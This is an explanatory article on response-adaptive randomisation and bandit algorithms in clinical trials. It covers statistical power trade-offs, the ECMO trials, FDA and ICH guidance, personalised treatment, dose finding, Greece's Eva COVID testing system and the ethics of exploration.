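Some policies are designed for statistical power, which equal groups don't always maximize. The most powerful split is usually close to the ratio of the two treatments' standard deviations. For success rates of 70% and 90%, that would put about 60% of patients on the worse treatment. Learning this split during a trial is risky. Baas and colleagues cite a policy of this type whose false-positive rate reached 82.2% in a trial of 50 participants. If every patient on one treatment has had the same outcome, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so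 the policy assigns few further patients to that treatment and an ordinary statistical test treats its success rate as known exactly.

Their own method instead searches for the policy with the highest average power, subject to limits on false positives. Combined with an exact test and a rule that protects assignments to the better treatment, it had substantially more power than equal randomisation and gave more patients the better treatment. The gain in power comes from planning the policy and the test together.

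### Compromise designs

The simplest compromise is the fewest-failures rule, which gives each patient the treatment with fewer failures so far. In the hospital's trial, it has power of 80% and produces 2.5 more successes than an equal split. The gain is small, but the trial loses almost no power. The hospital would still have to deal with the rule's predictable assignments.

Constrained randomised dynamic programming is a more flexible method that modifies the Bayes-optimal policy. It gives each patient the preferred treatment with a probability such as 90%, instead of always, so nobody can be sure of the next assignment. It also subtracts a penalty from the final score if either treatment ends up with too few patients. Backward recursion can still find the best policy under these rules. Villar and Jacko compare several versions with UCB policies, again using the z-test.

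| Design | Expected successes | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 37 patients, 80% random | 65.5 | 75% | 6.3% |
| UCB, coefficient 2 | 65.9 | 79% | 6.3% |
| Penalty below 22 patients, 90% random | 68.1 | 65% | 7.7% |
| UCB, coefficient 0.5 | 69.2 | 65% | 8.9% |
| Penalty below 15 patients, 95% random | 69.3 | 58% | 9.1% |
| UCB, coefficient 0.18 | 70.4 | 36% | 9.1% |
| Penalty below 7 patients, no randomness | 70.4 | 41% | 8.9% |

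Here "80% random" means that the patient gets the preferred treatment with a probability of 80%.

UCB1 achieves slightly more successes and slightly more power than the first constrained design, so it is a respectable compromise even though it wasn't designed for clinical trials. The constrained design has the advantage of real randomisation. With a mild penalty, the Bayes-optimal policy has more power than the tuned UCB policy for the same number of successes.

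A trial can begin by assigning patients to each treatment with equal probability. The results of this phase can replace a prior, and they also give the hospital a fair comparison that later decisions can't distort. But the longer this phase lasts, the fewer patients can benefit from its results.

### Trials with several treatments

A trial with more than two treatments can sometimes have both more power and more successes than it would with equal randomisation. Villar and Jacko reprint simulations of a 423-patient trial that compares three new treatments with a control, the existing treatment. Only one of the new treatments beats the control, by 20 percentage points.

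| Policy | Power | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 81% | 148 |
| UCB1 | 88% | 172 |
| Gittins index | 43% | 198 |
| Gittins index with a protected control group | 93% | 182 |

The last policy reserves a fixed share of patients for the control and uses the Gittins index to choose among the new treatments for everyone else. Its false-positive rate, counting all three comparisons with the control, was 3.4%.

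An equal split puts about a quarter of the patients on each of two treatments that turn out to be no better than the control. Moving those patients to the best new treatment makes its estimate more precise, and doesn't harm the trial as long as the control group stays large enough. Suppose the control has 106 patients in both designs, and the best new treatment has 106 under an equal split and 270 under the index policy. The difference of 0.2 between them is then 3.0 standard errors under the equal split and 3.7 under the index policy.

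The ordinary Gittins policy loses power because it also assigns few patients to the control. Protecting the control group reduces the number of successes by about 16, but the policy still produces 34 more than an equal split. There is also less pressure on this kind of trial, because companies often use multi-arm trials to choose treatments for a later confirmatory trial.

### A test based on the assignment probabilities

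Zetterstrom, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests*, studied adaptive trials with two treatments and found a case where adapting cost almost no power. They used Thompson sampling, which gives each patient the new treatment with the current probability, P, that it is better. Their tuned version uses

Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ),

where c rises from 0.1 at the start of the trial to 1 at the end. If P is 0.9, the next patient gets the new treatment with a probability of 55% at the start, 77% halfway through and 90% at the end. The policy stays close to equal randomisation while there is little evidence, and a few lucky results at the start can't tip it very far.

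An allocation probability test uses the policy's allocation probabilities as evidence. The original version counts how often the policy favoured the new treatment. The best version uses only the probability that the policy would assign the new treatment to one more patient after the trial, which reflects all the results. For Thompson sampling, this means concluding that the new treatment works when the posterior probability that it is better passes a threshold. Zetterstrom and colleagues set the threshold by simulation for a false positive rate of 5%.

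The method was tried on simulated patients modelled on a real 121-patient trial of Crosseal, a sealant that stops bleeding during liver surgery, which had not used adaptive randomisation. The outcome was the time until the bleeding stopped. The tuned policy gave 80% of patients the sealant, and the test had 86.6% power, compared with 87.2% for equal randomisation and a standard test. The average time fell from 376 seconds to 330.

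The result depends on several favourable conditions. The sealant had a large effect, and each result arrived within minutes. When the simulation recorded only whether the bleeding stopped within ten minutes, power was 82.5%, compared with 88.5% under equal randomisation. Untuned Thompson sampling had 64.8% power with the original outcome. For normally distributed outcomes, the method always had less power than equal randomisation in the simulations. The recommendations also apply only when there is no risk that success rates will change during the trial.

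### Late results and changing patients

Results in most trials take much longer than a few minutes. If the hospital enrols two patients a week and each outcome takes 24 weeks, it will have assigned 48 patients before the first result arrives.

Patients who enrol before the first results arrive are usually split equally between the treatments, so a delay can make the final comparison more reliable. In the 75-patient trial with results arriving 25 patients late, Villar and Jacko report that the delay slightly increased power and reduced bias but also reduced the benefit to patients. The constrained policy still put about 23% more patients on the better treatment than equal randomisation did. Another option is to adapt to an early sign of success, such as a tumour shrinking after six weeks, and keep survival for the final comparison. How well this works depends on how well the early sign predicts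 survival.

Success rates may also drift during the trial because doctors gain experience, other care improves or milder cases start to enrol. Suppose the two treatments are equally good, and both work for 30% of the first 74 patients and 50% of the last 74. An adaptive policy splits the first 74 patients equally, but the new treatment is ahead by luck, so it gets 67 of the last 74.

| | New treatment | Standard treatment |
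|---|---|---|
| First half | 11.1 successes in 37 | 11.1 successes in 37 |
| Second half | 33.5 successes in 67 | 3.5 successes in 7 |
| Success rate overall | 43% | 33% |

The new treatment seems ten percentage points better only because more of its patients came late. Under equal randomisation, both treatments would have a success rate of 40%. The hospital can avoid the error by comparing patients within each half, but only seven patients in the second half received the standard treatment, so most of the data from that half are of little use.

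Another defence is a randomisation test, which holds the patients' outcomes fixed and recalculates the assignments many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Zetterstrom and colleagues report that statisticians recommend these tests for controlling false positives, but that they greatly reduce power. The tests also require a policy that makes random choices, which rules out UCB1 and the Gittins index in their usual forms.

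### The dispute over response-adaptive randomisation

The best-known cautionary case is a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns whose lungs were failing. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who published the trial in 1985, drew each baby's treatment from an imaginary urn that began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. If a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and if it died, they added a ball for the other. The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional care and died, so the odds for the third baby were three to one in favour of ECMO. By the end, eleven babies had received ECMO, all of whom survived, and only one had received conventional care.

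The strength of this evidence depends on the test. Fisher's test treats the group sizes of eleven and one as fixed, so the one death among the twelve babies would fall in the group of one by chance 8% of the time. An exact test that accounts for the urn gives about 2%, if the urn decided all twelve assignments. This figure is lower because such a lopsided split would itself be unusual if ECMO were no better.

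The first trial's comparison rests on one baby who received conventional care, and many doctors wanted more evidence. In a Boston trial published in 1989, four of ten babies died under conventional care and none of nine died on ECMO before the doctors stopped randomising. A British trial published in 1996 finally gave a clear answer. In it, 54 of 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of 93 assigned to ECMO. The first trial had protected its own patients, but because its evidence was weak, doctors randomised some later babies to the worse treatment.

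Defenders of adaptive randomisation can reply that the urn started with too few balls. With five of each kind, the third baby's chance of getting ECMO would have been 58% instead of 75%, and more babies would probably have received conventional care.

Proschan and Evans argue more broadly against the method in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2020). They object to the bias from drift, the less precise estimates and the risk of revealing results during the trial. They add that group sizes vary so much that a fair number of trials give more patients the worse treatment. Villar, Robertson and Rosenberger replied in *The Temptation of Overgeneralizing Response-adaptive Randomization* (2021) that only particular designs have these faults. The figures for the 148-patient trial support their reply, since power ranges from 80% under the fewest-failures rule to 26% under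 the Bayes-optimal policy. But Villar also co-authored most of the favourable calculations in this section, and few of them include drift.

Another argument is that favouring the better treatment can require more patients. Korn and Freidlin, in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization* (2011), argue that the method offers trial patients little or no benefit once you account for the information it loses. For example, a trial with a fixed two-to-one split in favour of the better treatment would need about 162 patients to match the power of 148 split equally, and the expected number of failures would rise from 89 to 92.

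This comparison is a little unfair, because the 14 extra people would also need treatment if they weren't in the trial. If they got the better treatment after the smaller trial ended, there would be about 96 failures among the 162 people, so the unequal split would prevent four failures. But enrolling 14 more patients at $100,000 each would cost $1.4 million, or $350,000 for each failure avoided. Until the hospital learned which treatment was better, it would also sometimes give more patients the worse one.

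The ethical arguments also conflict. Supporters of adaptive allocation say it is hard to tell a patient that a coin toss will decide their treatment when the results so far favour one option. Opponents answer that evidence strong enough to justify odds of four to one may be too strong to give anyone the other treatment, and that weaker evidence is no reason to abandon equal odds. They prefer to keep the groups equal and stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear. This protects future patients sooner, but half of the trial's patients get the worse treatment until it stops.

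The case for adapting is stronger in platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop treatments midway. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, raises a drug's chance of assignment in the tumour types where it seems to work, while keeping a share of patients for the control group. REMAP-CAP, which tests treatments for severe pneumonia and enrolled many patients with COVID-19, also updates its assignment probabilities as results come in. But a platform trial doesn't need adaptive randomisation to be effective. The British RECOVERY trial used fixed proportions and found in 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from COVID-19. It enrolled thousands of patients within months and measured deaths after 28 days, so it could produce results quickly and then test other treatments.

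### What trials use and what regulators accept

These platform trials use versions of Thompson sampling or similar Bayesian rules. No drug trial appears to have assigned patients by a Gittins index, a Whittle index or a UCB policy. Villar and Jacko describe the use of bandit methods in clinical trials as "virtually non-existing", and Zetterstrom and colleagues report that Thompson-style Bayesian randomisation is the most common form of response-adaptive randomisation in practice. It benefits patients less than the Gittins index does in the hospital's trial, but it assigns treatments at random and continues assigning some patients to every treatment for longer.

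Regulators don't forbid adaptive assignment. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2019 guidance on adaptive designs allows response-adaptive randomisation if the analysis takes the design into account. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common standards, has also drafted a guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20. The draft acknowledges that adaptive designs could speed up drug development without lowering those standards. The FDA published it in the United States as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labelled "Not for implementation".

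*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. Some respondents in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* asked for the guideline to recognize platform trials explicitly.

E20 was still a draft in June 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one final guideline from that month's assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. The assembly met again in November, and a news item shown with GMP Publishing's *ICH* (2025) includes a stability testing guideline among those adopted there but doesn't mention E20.

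The other recent change concerns priors. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials that support a drug's approval, and invited comments until March 13 (FDA, 2026). *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026) explains that the draft covers borrowing data from earlier trials, which a company can do by including them in the prior. The FDA expects such methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to enrol.

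The Bayesian draft is mainly about how to draw conclusions from a trial, so a company could follow it and still assign equal numbers of patients to each treatment. It makes regulators more open to prior knowledge, which optimal learning uses and UCB1 does not. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that companies must justify their priors and, before the trial, define success and show, often by simulation, how the design would perform. A company using a UCB or index policy would have to calculate power and false-positive rates, as Villar and Jacko did, but for every plausible pair of success rates, allowing for delayed results and some drift.

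## How do these policies apply to choosing a treatment for an individual patient?

In the hospital's trial, each treatment has the same success rate for everyone. But a treatment that works for half of patients may help nearly everyone with one form of a disease and almost nobody with another. A doctor choosing for one person therefore needs to know how outcomes depend on traits such as age, test results or genes. This makes data even scarcer, because only some earlier patients resemble the current one.

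If the disease lasts for years, the doctor can also learn from the patient's own responses.

### One patient with four visits

Suppose a patient will see the doctor four times and get one of two drugs each time. The doctor expects a benefit of 0.8 from drug A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.7 from drug B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The benefit measured at each visit also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

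These beliefs are about how well each drug will work in this patient. Drug B may be an old drug with records from thousands of patients, but if its effect varies a lot from person to person, the doctor still can't predict how well it will work in this one.

The field version of the knowledge gradient adds the value of one test, multiplied by the number of later visits, to each drug's estimate.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
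|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Value of one test | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| Score with three visits to follow | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Score with one visit to follow | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Score on the last visit | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The doctor starts with B. This lowers the expected benefit of the first visit by 0.10 but raises that of each later visit by 0.11. If the patient tries B once and then stays with whichever drug looks better, the expected total is 3.43, compared with 3.20 for using A every time.

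If the first measured benefit is above about 0.75, which has a 47% chance, the policy stays with B for the second choice. If it is lower, the policy switches to A. A result of exactly 0.75 would raise B's estimate only to 0.73, still below A's, but B would remain uncertain enough to be worth another try. On the last visit, the policy picks the drug with the higher estimate. With the original beliefs, it would pick A.

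The diabetes case that Reyes and Powell describe is harder because there are about two dozen drugs. A patient can reasonably try only a few of them, so the doctor has to use the response to one drug to estimate how well others would work. Sulfonylureas and glinides, for example, are both secretagogues, which make the pancreas release more insulin. If beliefs about the two are correlated, a poor response to one also lowers the estimate for the other, which gives the doctor more reason to try a drug from another group.

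Reyes and Powell add that the choice remains difficult even when a drug is working, because another might work better. The four-visit calculation also assumes that the disease doesn't change between visits and that one drug's effects don't carry over to the next. If the patient changes diet at the same time, the doctor may mistake the diet's effect for the drug's.

### Learning from other patients

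A patient who needs an operation usually can't try several alternatives, so the evidence has to come from other patients. If the hospital's 148 patients fall into four equally common types, splitting them equally between two treatments gives 18 or 19 patients of each type per treatment. With eight treatments, the number drops to four or five.

The simplest approach is to count every combination of treatment and patient type as a separate arm. Villar and Rosenberger (2017), in *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials*, do this with the Gittins index. When a severely ill patient arrives, only the arms for severe illness are available, and the patient gets the treatment with the highest index among them. This is an approximation because the hospital can't control which type of patient arrives next. To make assignments random, Villar and Rosenberger enrol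 patients in blocks, simulate how often the index rule would choose each treatment in the next block, and use those frequencies as the assignment probabilities.

They applied the method to Sepsicool, a trial of external cooling for patients with septic shock and fever. In the original trial of 200 patients, 19% of the cooled group died within 14 days, compared with 34% of those not cooled. The table shows simulations of a redesigned trial with 450 patients in two severity groups.

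| Design | Expected deaths | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 119 | 91% |
| Thompson sampling | 105 | 89% |
| Gittins index, blocks of 30 | 90 | 42% |
| Gittins index, one patient at a time | 92 | 18% |

Cooling every patient would have led to about 84 deaths. The Gittins designs come close to that number, but they lose most of the trial's statistical power. Thompson sampling prevents half as many deaths as the best Gittins design and loses almost no power.

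We can learn little from this simulation about choosing treatments for individual patients, because cooling is better for both severity groups. Villar and Rosenberger also simulated a trial of 300 patients and three treatments in which the best treatment depends on the type of patient. A hospital that knew the best overall treatment and gave it to everyone would have about 158 successes, and one that knew and gave each type its own best treatment would have about 180. The Gittins rule averaged 171 successes, and equal randomisation averaged 132.

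The rule's power was 8% or less within each type. Reserving a third of the patients for the control treatment reduced the average number of successes to about 150, but gave higher power than equal randomisation for both types.

Using a separate arm for each combination of patient type and treatment becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Five yes-or-no traits give 32 types, so two treatments require 64 arms, with about two patients per arm in a trial of 148. The alternative is to use a result for one type as evidence about the others. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial, did this by assuming that each drug's effects in different genetic types varied around an overall effect for that drug.

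Alban, Chick and Zoumpoulis (2021), in *Expected Value of Information Methods for Contextual Ranking and Selection*, study trials meant to choose the best final treatment for each type of patient. When a patient arrives, their policy calculates, for each treatment, how much one more result would improve the final choice for every type. It averages these improvements, weighted by each type's share of the population, and assigns the patient the treatment with the highest average.

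The simulation included eight treatments and four patient types, with moderate correlations between effects that shared a treatment or a type. The table shows how many patients each method needed to bring the expected loss per later patient below a tenth of the prior's standard deviation.

| Method | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 253 |
| Value of information, ignoring correlations | 130 |
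| Value of information, using correlations | 116 |
| Value of information, also choosing which type to enrol next | 91 |

The policy needed only 116 patients to learn about 32 combinations, fewer than four for each. Most of the saving in patients came from choosing treatments by their value of information, and the correlations added relatively little. Beyond 148 patients, Alban and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with and without correlations. When the true effects were unrelated, the version that assumed correlations did worse by about the same margin. They didn't test a UCB policy, and they assumed that each outcome arrives before the next patient does.

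### The knee-replacement study

Real patients rarely fall into four distinct types. *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes* (Wang and Powell, 2016) uses the records of 212 knee replacements, in which no two patients were alike. The records listed 979 possible diagnoses and 772 procedures before the operation. Wang and Powell grouped diagnoses that often occurred together, then used a standard statistical method to select 31 patient traits.

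Each decision assigned a patient to one of 20 physicians. A case counted as a success if costs after the operation stayed below $4,937, which doesn't necessarily mean the patient recovered well. Costs stayed below that threshold for two-thirds of the patients.

Their model gives a weight to every trait and every physician, and adds them up:

log-odds of success = constant + weights of the patient's traits + weight of the physician.

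The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A patient with log-odds of 0 has a 50% chance of success, and a physician with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 62%. The same physician raises another patient's chance from 88% to 92%.

Each weight starts with a normally distributed belief. After a success or failure, the exact posterior no longer has a convenient form, so Wang and Powell replace it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. This is called the Laplace approximation, and it makes the value of information easy to estimate for each physician:

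1. Predict the patient's chance of success with that physician.
2. Update the weights as if the case had succeeded, and find the highest predicted chance among all 20 physicians. Do the same as if it had failed.
3. Average the two results according to the prediction in step 1, and subtract the highest chance under the current weights.

The policy then scores the physicians with the field version of the knowledge gradient, using the predicted chance of success as each one's estimate.

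A single success or failure provides little information, so the S-curve problem arises here too. Wang and Powell address it by shrinking the standard deviations of the beliefs when they calculate the value of information. They compare this to KG(\*), although shrinking the standard deviations discourages exploration, which KG(\*) encourages. The version that performed best halved the standard deviations. That fraction is a coefficient to tune, so this form of the knowledge gradient needs tuning, as a UCB policy does.

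In Wang and Powell's 500 simulated runs, the tuned knowledge gradient had the most successes. Always choosing the physician who looked best also did well, and random assignment did badly. They conclude that careful selection can raise success rates by around 25% compared with random assignment. They also tested Thompson sampling but not a UCB policy, though they write that UCB policies explore more than necessary.

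The patients' traits came from real records. Those records can't show what a case would have cost with a different physician, so Wang and Powell made up the true weights and simulated the outcomes. The 25% gain therefore depends on how much they assumed physicians differ.

The model also gives each physician the same weight for every patient, so it ranks the same physician best for all of them. To learn that one physician does better with older patients and another with heavier ones, the model would need a separate weight for each pair of physician and trait. With 20 physicians and 31 traits, that would add 620 weights to estimate from 212 patients. The study shows that the method can learn quickly while adjusting for differences between patients, but it doesn't show that the method can match patients to physicians.

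The choice of model is uncertain with so few patients. *Advances in decision-making under uncertainty*, a Princeton thesis, proposes combining several models to reduce the risk of relying on one that predicts badly.

### Safety and the choice of dose

A UCB policy gives a bonus to options that nobody knows much about. This can be dangerous when the options are doses, for example if doctors have given each of 12 cancer patients one of three doses of a new drug and then let UCB1 choose the next dose, with tumour shrinkage as the only measure of success.

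| Dose | Patients | Tumours that shrank | UCB1 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 1.41 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 2.23 |

UCB1 can give the next patient a high dose even if the only person who has received it nearly died of the side effects. It also tries every option once at the start, whereas dose-finding trials normally start with the lowest dose and work upwards.

Counting side effects as failures doesn't fully solve the problem, because doctors running dose-finding trials usually want the maximum tolerated dose (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019, *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*). This is the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to a target, typically between 20% and 35%. For traditional chemotherapy, doctors assume that benefit and harm both rise with the dose, so a very safe dose is probably too weak.

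UCB policies look for the highest value, and it isn't clear what optimism would mean when the goal is a side-effect rate close to 30%. The confidence intervals of several doses may all include 30%. The knowledge gradient would also need a new definition of the value of information. Aziz and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which needs only a definition of the best dose. For each patient, it draws a possible side-effect rate for every dose from the current beliefs and picks the dose whose drawn rate is closest to 30%.

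The simplest version provably gives each wrong dose as few patients as possible in the long run. But if the right dose has a side-effect rate of 30% and another has 50%, the main term of the proven limit for a trial of 30 patients is about 39 patients on the more toxic dose, which is more than the whole trial. It also starts with identical, independent priors for all the doses, so the first patient is as likely to get the highest dose as the lowest.

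More realistic versions assume that side effects become more common as the dose increases, so a bad reaction to the middle dose also raises the estimated risk of the high dose. In simulations, these versions typically did better than established dose-finding methods.

Random draws are also a problem in very small trials. If three patients have taken a dose without serious side effects, a Beta(1,1) prior on the risk of such effects becomes Beta(1,4), which has a mean of 20%. About one in twenty random draws from this distribution is above 52%. *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2022) therefore considers versions with less randomness, including one with no random draws.

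Later trials compare doses on both benefit and safety. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one Thompson sampler for benefit and another for safety. For each patient, the policy draws a benefit score and a safety score for every dose, based on the patient's traits, and favours the dose with the highest weighted average. It also gives every dose a minimum probability of being assigned.

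In simulated trials of 200 patients, with three doses and a placebo, a sampler based only on benefit had a larger safety loss than equal randomisation, because it gave many patients the most effective but least safe dose. Adding the safety scores to the sampler reduced its safety loss below that of equal randomisation. However, its loss in benefit was larger than the benefit-only sampler's, and its trials lasted slightly longer than those with equal randomisation.

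Kanrar and colleagues also resampled data from a 654-person trial of five doses of a drug for alopecia areata, a disease that causes hair loss. They had to estimate how each person would have responded to the doses that person didn't take. The benefit-only policy favoured the highest dose. With equal weights on benefit and safety, the new policy favoured the third-highest dose, which was later approved.

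This agreement depends on the weights given to benefit and safety. The highest dose had an average benefit score of 0.44 and a safety score of −0.30, compared with 0.31 and −0.11 for the approved dose. Raising the weight on benefit from 50% to 60% would put the highest dose narrowly ahead. A weighted average also allows a large enough benefit to make up for any amount of harm, unlike a fixed limit on side effects. Kanrar and colleagues warn that their method may not suit trials smaller than the ones they studied.

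### Scarce tests at the Greek border

Few of these methods have been used in practice. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found that only a small number of studies had solved large problems outside simulations. Its main exception is Eva, a system that chose which travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 points of entry to Greece from August to the end of October 2020.

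Eva's arms were types of traveller, defined by country, region, age and sex, and a success was finding an infected person without symptoms. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, report about 5,400 tests a day in August and September, enough for roughly 17% of arrivals. Only about two travellers in a thousand were infected, so testing 5,400 at random would have found around 11 cases a day. Despite the large number of tests, the system had few positive results to learn from.

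Each type had an optimistic Gittins index, which combines the estimated infection rate with its uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues wanted scores that officials could understand. They also found that existing bandit methods either couldn't handle the practical constraints or explored too much when infection rates kept changing.

Test results took one to two days to arrive, and such delays are a more serious problem in drug trials. Eva handled the delay by updating its estimates as if pending tests had already returned the expected results. If 500 travellers from Madrid were awaiting results, the estimated infection rate for Madrid stayed the same but its uncertainty shrank. Eva therefore didn't send another large group for testing just to learn what the pending tests would soon show.

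Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Tests were less scarce in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of them, and the advantage over random testing fell to 1.36 times.

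These are estimates, because Greece didn't run a random policy alongside Eva. Bastani and colleagues knew how likely Eva was to test each type, so they could give more weight to infections found in types it seldom tested. Neither comparison involves another bandit policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the index, or how much a UCB policy or one that always tested the riskiest types would have achieved.

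### Consent and the cost of exploration

In the four-visit example, the patient who risks trying drug B also benefits from what the doctor learns. The doctor can explain the trade-off, and the patient can decide whether it is worthwhile. A patient who wants relief now may reasonably prefer drug A.

In a trial, most of the benefit goes to other people, and the scores don't limit how much one patient may lose. Suppose the patient comes only once, but 100 similar patients will follow. The field version of the knowledge gradient would then choose B even if B's expected benefit were 0.2 instead of 0.7, because B would score 1.25 and A 0.80. The patient would then receive a treatment with a quarter of A's expected benefit. Anyone asked to join such a trial should know that their treatment may not be the one that looks best for them. The designers could also limit the expected loss for any one patient.

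The policy of Alban and colleagues shares information across patient types and normally weights each type by its share of the population. A patient with a rare type of disease might therefore get a treatment mainly because the result would help people with a common type. The designers can give rare types more weight, although this makes the average result somewhat worse. Choosing which type to enrol next would reduce the trial from 116 patients to 91, but the hospital would have to turn some people away because it could learn more from others.

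Under Wang and Powell's policy, a hospital would sometimes send a patient to a less promising physician to find out whose cases cost less. Much of the saving could go to the hospital rather than to patients, because a payment scheme that the US government proposed in 2016 could require the hospital to repay Medicare part of the cost of an expensive knee replacement. A patient might accept being sent to that physician if it led to a better recovery, but the study didn't measure recovery.

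At the Greek border, travellers chosen for a test had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while they waited for the result, and nearly all of them were uninfected. Eva chose some of them mainly because it had too little recent data on people like them. The designers worked with lawyers and privacy experts to collect as little information as possible, and Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece* reports that they didn't ask for occupations or travel itineraries. Eva therefore couldn't distinguish cautious from careless travellers of the same age, sex and home region, so both were equally likely to lose a day or two of their trip.
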